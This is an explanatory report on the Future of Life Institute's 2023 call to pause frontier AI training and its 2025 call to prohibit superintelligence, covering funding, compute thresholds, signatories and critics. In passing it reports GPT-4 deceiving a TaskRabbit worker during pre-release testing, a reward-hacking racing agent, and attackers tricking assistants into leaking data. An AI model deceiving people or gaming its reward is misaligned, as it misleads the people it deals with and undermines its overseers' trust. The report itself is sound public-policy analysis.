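# MIT physicists' campaigns to pause frontier AI and prohibit superintelligence

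## Who is behind the campaigns, and what do they want?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, above all from artificial intelligence (AI). In March 2023 it published "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter" (the 2023 letter), which asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. In October 2025 it released the "Statement on Superintelligence" (the 2025 statement), which called for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The best-known campaigner is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT),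 who co-founded FLI and now chairs it.

The label "MIT physicists" fits only two of the people involved, Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Tegmark leads the campaigns. Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, spoke on the panel at FLI's launch event in 2014, and reports of the 2025 statement list him as a signatory, but he is not on FLI's board or staff. FLI's other leading physicist, Anthony Aguirre, works at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The campaigns are not run by MIT. FLI held its launch event there, but it is a separate Pennsylvania corporation with its own board and money.

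### Tegmark and Aguirre

Tegmark grew up in Stockholm, where he took degrees in economics and physics, and completed his doctorate at Berkeley in 1994. He joined MIT in September 2004. According to his MIT faculty biography, *Max Tegmark*, he spent most of his first 25 years as a researcher working on cosmology and quantum information. He specialised in precision cosmology, which combines theory with new measurements to narrow the possible values of a cosmological model's free parameters. He still does some of this work, but he now mainly studies what he calls the physics of intelligence, using physicists' methods to understand brains and AI systems.

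That move produced a body of machine learning papers. ML Anthology's *Tegmark, Max*, an index of publications in the field, lists several at NeurIPS and ICML, two of its main conferences. A 2022 paper with Ziming Liu and others offers a theory of "grokking", in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and only much later, abruptly, begins to get new ones right. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) is an attempt to explain why networks improve so regularly as they grow. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Tegmark and three colleagues analysed small networks that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and found that different networks used different procedures to do it. A speaker's biography, UNLEASH's *Max Tegmark*, lists his current interests as mechanistic interpretability (working out what computations a trained network performs)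 and provably safe AI. Most of this research is about understanding networks rather than building the largest ones, but it means he comes to the AI debate as a working researcher as well as a campaigner.

Tegmark reached a general audience with *Life 3.0* (2017). The title refers to the third of three stages of life, according to an unofficial outline of the book, expanding.mind's *Life 3.0*. In the first stage, life acquires both its body and its behaviour by evolution, as bacteria do. In the second it can learn new behaviour, as humans can. In the third it can also redesign its body, and Tegmark's candidate for that stage is advanced AI. He treated both flourishing and extinction as possible outcomes. By 2023 he sounded much more pessimistic, telling TIME that his biggest concern about the adoption of AI was that humanity would go extinct in the coming decades.

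Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for years, and SCAI's *Max TEGMARK* (2025), a Singapore conference listing from April, gives him that title. FLI's *Our people* page now lists him as Founder and Chair, and Aguirre as President and CEO.

Aguirre's path was similar. He earned his doctorate at Harvard and holds a chair in the physics of information at Santa Cruz, according to the OECD's profile *Anthony Aguirre*. He also co-founded Metaculus, a forecasting website, and the Foundational Questions Institute, which funds research in fundamental physics. Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page describes his specialty as eternal inflation, the idea that the universe's rapid early expansion never stops in some regions.

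### FLI's founders and its money

Five people founded FLI in 2014: Tegmark, Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the DeepMind research scientist Viktoriya Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark, then a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. The same five make up its board today.

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) its first large gift, $10 million in January 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). In the original announcement, reproduced in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk said he gave the money because he agreed with leading researchers that AI safety mattered. FLI awarded about $7 million in grants to 37 projects in the first round. Musk was still an adviser to FLI when he signed the 2023 letter. He now owns an AI company, and FLI says on its *Finances* page that it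 takes no money from that company, any other AI developer, Big Tech or governments.

A far larger donation came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. He gave cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. FLI calls him its largest donor by far and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. His later complaints make that easier to believe. In March 2026, after raising his concerns privately, he criticised FLI publicly. According to CoinDesk (2026), his message was that FLI had turned away from the approach he believed in and was spending the money in ways that made him uncomfortable. He also said that some of FLI's recent work had "heartened" him.

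It is harder to trace where the money is now. According to its accounts, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) passed on $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations in 2022, and by the end of 2023 it had only $1.2 million in net assets. Its income recovered to $21.3 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, and to $45.4 million in 2025. FLI's *Financial Statements* attribute $45.2 million of the 2025 income to the Lightcone Foundation, a related non-profit whose board includes FLI's executive director. The accounts don't show where Lightcone got its money. FLI says that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment and that such funds covered the gap between its income and its spending in 2025. Lightcone may well hold what remains of the gift, but this is an inference.

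FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on marketing and communications. Excluding grants, it spent $17.6 million on its own programmes, up from $5.4 million in 2023, the year of the pause letter. So the campaign for a prohibition has had the backing of a much richer organisation than the campaign for a pause did.

### The terms of the debate

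A system such as GPT-4 is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers do not write its behaviour out as rules. They train it: the network predicts the next piece of a text, an algorithm measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and the cycle repeats over trillions of pieces. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that the whole process takes. For language models a standard approximation is

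C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, that is, words or parts of words, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

People who want to limit AI care about this quantity because an inspector could in principle estimate it from chips and running time, while machine intelligence has no agreed unit. But it is only a rough measure of a system's ability. As algorithms improve, developers get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed limit will allow stronger systems over time.

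Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so which models qualify changes. GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 and is well behind it now.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches capable humans at almost any cognitive task. Superintelligence means one that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all such tasks. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a news article from November 2026, describes superintelligence as AI that also improves itself. In the 2025 statement, FLI used the simpler definition, which depends only on performance.

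Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. If developers train a chatbot on users' ratings, and users rate flattery above unwelcome truths, the chatbot may become very good at flattery. It would then be capable but misaligned, and more training on the same ratings would worsen the problem. People can notice this fault in a chatbot and retrain it, but the campaigners fear a system too capable for anyone to correct or switch off. Tegmark told TIME that the companies racing to build superhuman AI have no satisfactory way to make it safe.

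### From research to prohibition

At its first conference, in Puerto Rico in January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) circulated an open letter that set out research priorities for AI and did not ask anyone to stop. Stephen Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers signed it. FLI's *FLI Open Letters* page now lists 11,251 signatures. The signatories expected huge benefits from AI and wanted research on how to get them while avoiding "potential pitfalls". An accompanying document divided the work into four problems: verification (did the engineers build the system right?), validity (did they build the right system?), security against outside interference, and control (if the system is wrong, can they still fix it?). Tegmark wanted common ground between people who saw superintelligence as a threat to human existence and people who thought the press had exaggerated the danger, and both groups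 could sign a request for research.

The Asilomar AI Principles, which FLI drew up from a January 2017 conference in California, went further by setting norms of conduct. Under one principle, developers should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety. Under another, superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, which is a condition on how people build it and rests on the assumption that building it is permissible.

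Some of this older outlook remains on FLI's website. Below the staff list, FLI advises readers that the way to a safer future is "not to impede the development of this new technology but to accelerate our wisdom". It adds that the research may take decades, so it is prudent to start now. This advice makes sense if powerful AI is also decades away. But if it is a few years away, research that takes decades will come too late, and anyone who still thinks the research is necessary has a reason to want AI delayed. This fits Tegmark's explanation to TIME in 2023 that AI had grown in power faster than he expected and regulation had moved more slowly.

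By then FLI had also campaigned for bans on weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Our history* page, it mobilised 3,700 scientists in support of the 2017 United Nations treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Before that, it had published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers against autonomous weapons. The 2023 letter, which drew 31,810 signatures, called for a halt to AI research itself, but only for a limited time and only for the largest systems. In the TIME interview a few months later, Tegmark proposed a more permanent measure, an approval system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, under which experts would have to clear potentially dangerous AI products before launch. In the 2025 statement, FLI called for a halt that would last until certain conditions were met, rather than for a fixed period.

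Tegmark wants more than the 2025 statement calls for. According to a January 2026 profile in the Italian outlet Key4biz, he objects to AGI as well as superintelligence, but welcomes AI for defined purposes in medicine and scientific research, which campaigners call "tool AI". The profile also describes a split among people who work on AI safety, between those trying to make AGI safe and those who would rather nobody built it. Both groups could support the 2015 letter, but a prohibition is harder for them to agree on, because people who expect to solve alignment by working on ever stronger systems need those systems to exist.

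FLI has changed its audience too. In 2023 it addressed the laboratories first, with governments as a fallback. Tegmark now argues that the companies cannot stop by themselves. He told Corriere della Sera, according to Newsbomb's Greek-language report *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι ήδη εκτός ελέγχου»*, that the companies' leaders understand the danger but do not trust one another, and that the rest of the world has to help them out of the race. He also said that loss of control over AI has already happened, a stronger claim than anything in the two documents.

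### Main events

- May 2014: FLI holds its launch event at MIT.
- January 2015: FLI publishes its letter on research priorities, and Musk gives $10 million.
- January 2017: FLI holds the Asilomar conference, the source of its AI principles.
- August 2017: Tegmark publishes *Life 3.0*.
- August 2018: California's legislature endorses the Asilomar principles.
- 2021: Buterin makes his donation.
- March 2023: FLI publishes the 2023 letter, calling for a pause of at least six months.
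- June 2024: FLI includes pausing advanced AI in an updated statement of its position.
- 22 October 2025: FLI releases the 2025 statement, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- March 2026: FLI launches the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which repeats the call for a prohibition.
- November 2026: US Representative Yassamin Ansari calls for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

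## What did the 2023 letter ask AI laboratories to do?

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) claimed that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It then asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda; whether they should automate every job, even the fulfilling ones; whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart and replace them; and whether they should risk losing control of their civilisation.

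FLI left these questions open but argued that the unelected heads of technology companies should not decide them. A halt to new training runs would have helped much less with propaganda than with nonhuman minds. Systems that could write propaganda were already on sale in March 2023 and would have stayed on sale, but the nonhuman minds did not exist yet, so a halt could at least have delayed them.

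After the questions, FLI stated a general rule that laboratories should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be good and its risks manageable, and that systems with larger effects require more confidence. FLI also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increase their computing power. FLI replied, "That point is now."

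### The demands

FLI called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". These conditions follow from FLI's belief that the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on. A company in that position can stop safely only if it can see that its rivals have stopped too. But FLI did not say how to verify the pause, as Fortune (2023) pointed out in its report on the launch.

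FLI called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. It did not say which governments should act, under what law, or how long they should wait first.

During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write a shared set of safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols had to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction, and a very high one for software that its own makers do not fully understand. In a footnote, FLI claimed "ample legal precedent" for it and cited the OECD's AI principles, under which AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". The OECD's test is weaker, because a car can pass it by posing a risk that most people accept as reasonable, even though nobody could show beyond reasonable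 doubt that the car is safe.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also wanted researchers to focus on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy, among other improvements. Finally, it asked developers to work with policymakers on seven governance measures, but the letter does little more than list them. FLI provided most of the details three weeks later in a paper for policymakers, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023).

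| Measure in the letter | What FLI recommended in April 2023 |
|---|---|
| New regulators for AI | National agencies that can set a threshold for oversight, require impact assessments and act on the results |
| Tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | A risk assessment before an organisation gets access to large amounts of specialised computing power, and identity checks on customers who buy the hardware or rent it |
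| Provenance and watermarking | Compulsory watermarks inside models, so that developers can trace leaks, and laws that make operators disclose when a user is talking to a chatbot |
| Auditing and certification | Certification by accredited outside auditors before release |
| Liability for harm | Strict liability (no need to prove fault) for developers of general-purpose systems |
| Public money for safety research | At least 25% of the resources of any new national AI laboratory |
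| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | No specific recommendation |

The April paper also comes closer to explaining how a pause could be verified. In it, FLI proposed that governments monitor the use of computing power in data centres, and that chip firmware alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs. Neither system existed in 2023, so governments would have had to build them before they could check compliance with a pause that was supposed to start immediately.

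In the same paper, FLI wrote that it had asked laboratories to stop until they had protocols to ensure that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter set a minimum length for the pause but no such condition for ending it. A pause that lasts until developers can prove safety might last for years, and in that respect the paper's April wording is already close to the 2025 statement.

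### What the pause would have left alone

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) said explicitly that it did not want to stop AI development in general. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, explained that laboratories could continue other research and people could keep using products already on the market. For example, a hospital could keep its image classifier, a university could train a new translation model, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-4. The pause applied, in FLI's words, to "a very small pool of actors".

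### "More powerful than GPT-4"

The letter's weakest term is "more powerful", which determines who has to stop but which FLI did not define. If it refers to what a system can do, a laboratory cannot be sure that a model exceeds the limit until it has trained it, which is too late for a rule about training. The term also conflicts with FLI's request for better versions of existing systems, because a more accurate GPT-4 is arguably more powerful than GPT-4.

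In its FAQ, FLI conceded that people might not know what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and suggested training compute as the measure. It said most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold", but it gave no number. Elsewhere in the FAQ it described the pause as applying to models "larger" than GPT-4, which is a different test. A model smaller than GPT-4 could still exceed a threshold set at GPT-4's training compute. For example, a model with half of GPT-4's parameters, trained on four times as much text, would use twice the compute.

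A rough calculation shows where that threshold would have been. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, and in the April paper FLI used an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch. He put it at about 7,000% more than for GPT-3, or 71 times as much. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so by the standard approximation

GPT-3: 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

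GPT-4: 71 × 3.2 × 10²³ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

By the same estimate, GPT-4 had used about eight times as much training compute as the next-highest model, Google's Minerva. So in March 2023 a threshold at GPT-4's level would have been above every other model in FLI's comparison. A developer at Minerva's level could have increased its training compute almost eightfold without breaking the pause.

An early draft of the letter, quoted in Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, named "the currently-being-trained GPT-5" as a system the pause should cover. OpenAI, the company closest to the letter's limit, told Wired that it was not training GPT-5, and FLI removed the phrase. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the denial at an MIT event in April and said the company "won't for some time", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He also complained that the letter lacked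 technical detail about where a pause was needed. If he was right about GPT-5, full compliance might have required little change from OpenAI at first. The pause would mainly have kept OpenAI, or a rival trying to overtake it, from starting new training runs.

Because OpenAI kept the figure secret, no other company knew exactly what the limit was. A regulator would have had to choose a number from outside estimates or force OpenAI to disclose it.

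Compute was still the most usable measure FLI had, but Tegmark, its president, did not think the link between compute and ability was fixed. In an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, he said that developers were using far more hardware than necessary to compensate for "incredibly lousy software", and that the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, proves that much less could be enough.

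### Who wrote it and who signed

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, other AI experts and the heads of several non-profits that work on AI. The other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper for an MIT course, reports that FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before publishing the letter. These people could sign or decline but could not change the text, which is one reason a signature is poor evidence that the signatory agreed with every line.

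FLI dates the letter 22 March, but most people saw it about a week later. VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* says it came out on a Tuesday, presumably 28 March. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the institute Bengio directed, says he signed on 29 March.

FLI had meant to keep the text under embargo until it was ready, but someone shared it on social media early, while anyone could still use the signature form. Pranksters added the names of Altman and Bill Gates. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Aguirre confirmed both signatures were fake and said FLI had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name reappeared after the embargo ended, and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared near the top of the list. Other false entries included the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Meta's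 chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, who publicly rejected the letter, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'*.

FLI responded to the fake signatures by holding back new names until it could check them. It told VICE that it had verified all signatories through direct communication, but the notice on its website covered only the names near the top of the list. Those names gave the letter its authority, and the main ones were genuine. Reuters confirmed Musk's signature, for example. The fakes damaged FLI's reputation for care more than they damaged the list itself. VICE reported that nobody from OpenAI signed.

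### How many people signed?

Published counts of the letter's signatories range from about 1,100 to over 50,000. On 29 March the public list had just over 1,100 names, and two days later Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed more than 30,000. Both figures can be right, because much of the early spread comes from signatures the institute collected while it had stopped displaying them.

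The reported signature totals then fell. FLI's April paper gave "over 20,000", and a report on forecasts by Metaculus, the website Aguirre co-founded, gave over 25,000 within five weeks of the letter's release. Probably either these totals included only names that FLI had checked, or FLI had removed many of the first 30,000. In September, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires* (2023) again gave more than 30,000.

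The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has displayed two different exact signature counts for the letter on its website. A copy of the page for *Pause Giant AI Experiments* from 23 February 2026 shows 33,705, and a copy from after March 2026 shows 31,810. The lower number also appears on an older copy of FLI's index of open letters, from before the 2025 statement, so the count seems to have risen and then returned to exactly the same figure. Deleting about 1,900 names would be unlikely to produce that match. More likely, 31,810 is an old stored value that the website sometimes displays instead of the current count, though this is a guess.

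The figure of over 50,000 comes from Struckman and Kupiec, who gave it without explanation less than two months after the letter was published. It may include every submission, even fakes and duplicates. FLI was still claiming only "more than 30,000" four months later, so a little over 30,000 is the safest figure.

### FLI's replies to objections

Some critics accused FLI of feeding AI hype. FLI replied in the FAQ that current systems were already competitive with people at many tasks, that many leading scientists thought AGI was achievable, and that no natural law ruled it out. It admitted that it might be wrong, but the consequences would be profound if it was right, so it preferred to act on the assumption that AGI could come sooner than many expected.

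For readers who still thought AGI was hype, FLI gave three examples of danger from existing AI. Researchers had shown that a model for designing drugs could generate biochemical weapons. GPT-4, in a pre-release test, had tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. A man had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. These are reasons to regulate AI, but they are weak reasons for this particular pause, which would have left all three models in use because none was more powerful than GPT-4.

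FLI also denied that it neglected present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and the concentration of economic power among its concerns, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI. It argued that work on one set of problems does not exclude work on the other. This is a fair defence of FLI's record, but it does not settle whether the letter drew attention away from those harms, as many researchers complained.

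FLI gave two responses to the fear that other countries would catch up. It argued that nobody "wins" by building a system that may be uncontrollable, an argument Tegmark later developed into the idea of a suicide race. It also argued that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. According to Scandinavian Mind, FLI chose that length so that nobody would need to worry about China getting a head start. The estimated eightfold gap in compute between GPT-4 and the next model gives the second argument some support.

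FLI accepted that six months was too short for the work that justified the pause, writing that its governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped that a pause would build the political will for them. If governments had then extended the pause until the measures were in place, FLI could no longer have reassured people by pointing out that it was short.

### The recombinant DNA precedent

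FLI cited the 1975 Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA as a precedent. According to the FAQ, possible hazards had led scientists "in the 60's and 70's" to halt experiments that joined genetic material from different organisms. The conference then let scientists and officials prohibit some experiments and write rules for the rest, and biotechnology made huge progress.

The outline is right, but the dates and scope are imprecise. Biologists developed recombinant DNA techniques only in the early 1970s. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Other work with recombinant DNA could continue. At Asilomar in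 February 1975, participants replaced the moratorium with safety precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk, and advised against the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines on that basis in 1976.

The halt that Berg and his colleagues asked for is a good precedent in some ways. It was voluntary, lasted about seven months, and ended in rules that allowed the research to go on. It was also narrow, like the pause FLI wanted. But Berg and his colleagues worked in the field and were asking themselves to stop, along with a fairly small community of mostly academic scientists, many of whom depended on government grants. They described the experiments by what went into them, so a biologist could tell beforehand whether a planned experiment was covered. FLI was an outside group asking companies to stop, and Microsoft had put $10 billion into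 one of them.

FLI's examples in the letter were human cloning, changes to the human germline (genes that pass to descendants), eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. FLI did not mention recombinant DNA. The restrictions on cloning and eugenics especially were meant to be permanent, so they are better precedents for a prohibition than for a six-month pause.

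### What Tegmark expected

No laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. Six months later Tegmark told Albergotti that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" and that his main goal had been to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down, when people anxious about it feared looking like Luddites. He gave The Guardian (2023) a similar account and called the letter a success. He said many corporate leaders had privately told him they wanted a pause, but that "no company can pause alone". Fortune (2023) reported that Musk, who also signed the letter, had told a conference in Paris in June that he hadn't thought anyone would agree to the pause and had wanted to put his view on record.

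In the FAQ, FLI wrote that its "central hope" was that the companies would pause and use the time to coordinate, which is a reason for caution about any later claim that it never expected success. But FLI could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, and there are signs that it had doubts at the time. In the newsletter announcing the letter, FLI recalled the Manhattan Project physicists who in 1945 unsuccessfully urged the US government not to use the atomic bomb on Japanese cities. It then asked readers how likely AI laboratories under commercial and geopolitical pressure were to pause. In the April paper, it offered governments its recommendations "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call".

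Tegmark still wanted a pause in September. He told The Guardian that developers should not make models more powerful than existing ones until they could meet agreed safety standards, and that agreeing on the standards would "naturally cause the pause".

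## How did machine learning researchers respond to the 2023 letter?

Machine learning researchers disagreed about the 2023 letter, but fear of AI did not neatly separate its supporters from its critics. Many signatories worried mainly about harm from existing systems, which several of the letter's sharpest critics had been writing about for years. The two groups disagreed about whether a call for a pause from an organisation that talks about extinction would help reduce that harm.

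### Why researchers signed

The best evidence on the signatories comes from Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, the two MIT students whose course paper reported over 50,000 signatures. In April and May 2023 they emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions, some through an online form, and spoke to 21 signatories in person.

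Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not believe in the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected a pause, and he did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line".

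They signed anyway because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted somebody to say so in public. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of the Witwatersrand, worried more about speed in AI than in other software. Developers usually release a product, see what goes wrong and revise it, but with AI he thought there might be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right".

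Some signatories hoped to help the developers. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, presumably because a manager who wanted to delay a release could now point to hundreds of experts. Others hoped to influence governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Vardi wanted the public to notice. He considered the letter the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

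Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the most technical reason for signing. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer specifies the reward but cannot know in advance what behaviour will maximise it. Struckman and Kupiec give the example of a racing game in which a system rewarded for its score may drive in circles collecting coins that keep reappearing, instead of finishing the course. Barto complained that AI developers release such systems without the testing other engineers consider normal. A civil engineer does not test a new kind of bridge by letting the public use it. But Barto also said that regulation should not inhibit research, and he called this a quandary. The letter asked laboratories to stop training runs, which are a large part of research in this field.

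The interviewees worried mostly about the present or the near future. Most mentioned job losses. They also talked about misinformation, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, and the power of a few companies. Winfield was angry about outsourced content moderators, who spend hours a day looking at disturbing material for low pay and without psychological support. James Koppel, a software researcher, was unusual in fearing extinction most. He thought nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to try.

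Vardi signed the letter despite disagreeing with it, which shows that a signature reveals little about the signer's views. He declined to say whether doomsday was coming and wanted people to deal with "the clear and present danger", such as better phishing emails and the automation of white-collar work. Yet he was also one of three respondents, including MIT's Phillip Isola, who raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, which would go well beyond what the letter asked for.

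Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge the limits of their sample. It is very small, it includes nobody who refused to sign, and they deliberately wrote to extra people from MIT. About three-quarters of the people they emailed did not respond. The paper has not been peer reviewed. The timing also matters, because by late April it was obvious that no laboratory was going to pause, which made it easy for signatories to say they had never expected a pause. The paper is therefore good evidence that signatories had very different reasons for signing, but weak evidence of how common each reason was.

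### Did it distract from present harms?

The best-known objection came from four researchers whose work FLI had cited in support of the letter. The letter's first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the costs and risks of ever larger language models. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that benefited FLI's supporters. She added that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

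Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a joint reply on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, and with its point that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these points. They blamed longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the distant future, for distracting from harms that were already happening: companies exploiting workers and taking data without consent, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power.

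They overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of these harms. FLI had asked about machines flooding information channels with propaganda, recommended ways to tell synthetic media from real, and objected to a few executives deciding for everyone. But the letter did not mention the people who label training data and filter violent text, or the artists whose pictures companies use.

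Bender, Gebru and their colleagues had a deeper complaint: calling a language model a "powerful digital mind" leads people to treat the model as the one acting and overlook the responsibility of the company that built it. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for what their products produce. They also rejected the idea that people can only speed up or slow down AI development. In their view, companies had chosen to build ever larger models for profit, and regulation could change those choices.

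FLI could accept much of this, and three weeks later it recommended strict liability for developers in its paper for policymakers. One can believe that AI might escape human control and still hold its makers responsible. The two sides disagreed about how to use limited political attention. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said that the focus on hypothetical and long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now", according to the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*.

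The interviews with signatories suggest that concern about one kind of risk does not push out concern about the other. Winfield's complaint about content moderators would have fit in the DAIR statement, and he signed the letter partly to bring in regulators. But the critics were talking about public debate, and they had a point about that. Newspaper coverage focused on Musk and the loss of civilisation, so few readers would have learned that many signatories were worried about phishing.

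### The wrong risks and the wrong remedy

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, made a more detailed case against the letter in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They agreed that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main areas of risk, but argued that in each one FLI had chosen a speculative danger and missed a real one.

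| Area | The danger in the letter | The danger Kapoor and Narayanan saw |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Machines that flood the world with propaganda | People who trust a chatbot's errors |
| Work | The automation of all jobs | Companies that gain power over workers and use artists' work without payment |
| Safety | Nonhuman minds that replace people | Attackers who trick AI assistants into leaking data or shutting systems down |

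On misinformation, they pointed out that distributing propaganda had always been harder than writing it, and that language models did not help much with distribution. Open models good enough to write disinformation had been available for some time, but no prominent campaign had been based on them. Careless use, however, had already harmed people. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41.

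Researchers objected to the letter's evidence about AI's ability to do human work. FLI had claimed that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, citing OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, which reported high scores on exams such as the bar. People who pass such exams usually have other skills that the exams don't test. A model can pass without those skills, so its score is weak evidence that it could do a lawyer's job. Kapoor and Narayanan called the letter "criti-hype", criticism that advertises a product by exaggerating its power.

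They also thought a pause was the wrong kind of measure. Governments can contain nuclear weapons because they are expensive and few people can make them. Language models were far cheaper, their cost was falling fast, and the know-how was already widespread. A compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model, in the same class as GPT-3, ran on a 2020 laptop. This is a good argument against trying to contain a model like GPT-3, but FLI's pause applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, which very few companies could build. Falling costs are a bigger problem for a limit that lasts for years, since more developers will be able to cross it over time.

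It is harder to answer their claim that larger models were no longer the main source of new abilities, and that developers now gained more by connecting existing models to other software. They expected new risks to come from the thousands of resulting applications. If they were right, a halt to training would have missed much of the change, because developers could have kept giving GPT-4 new tools for all six months without breaking the pause.

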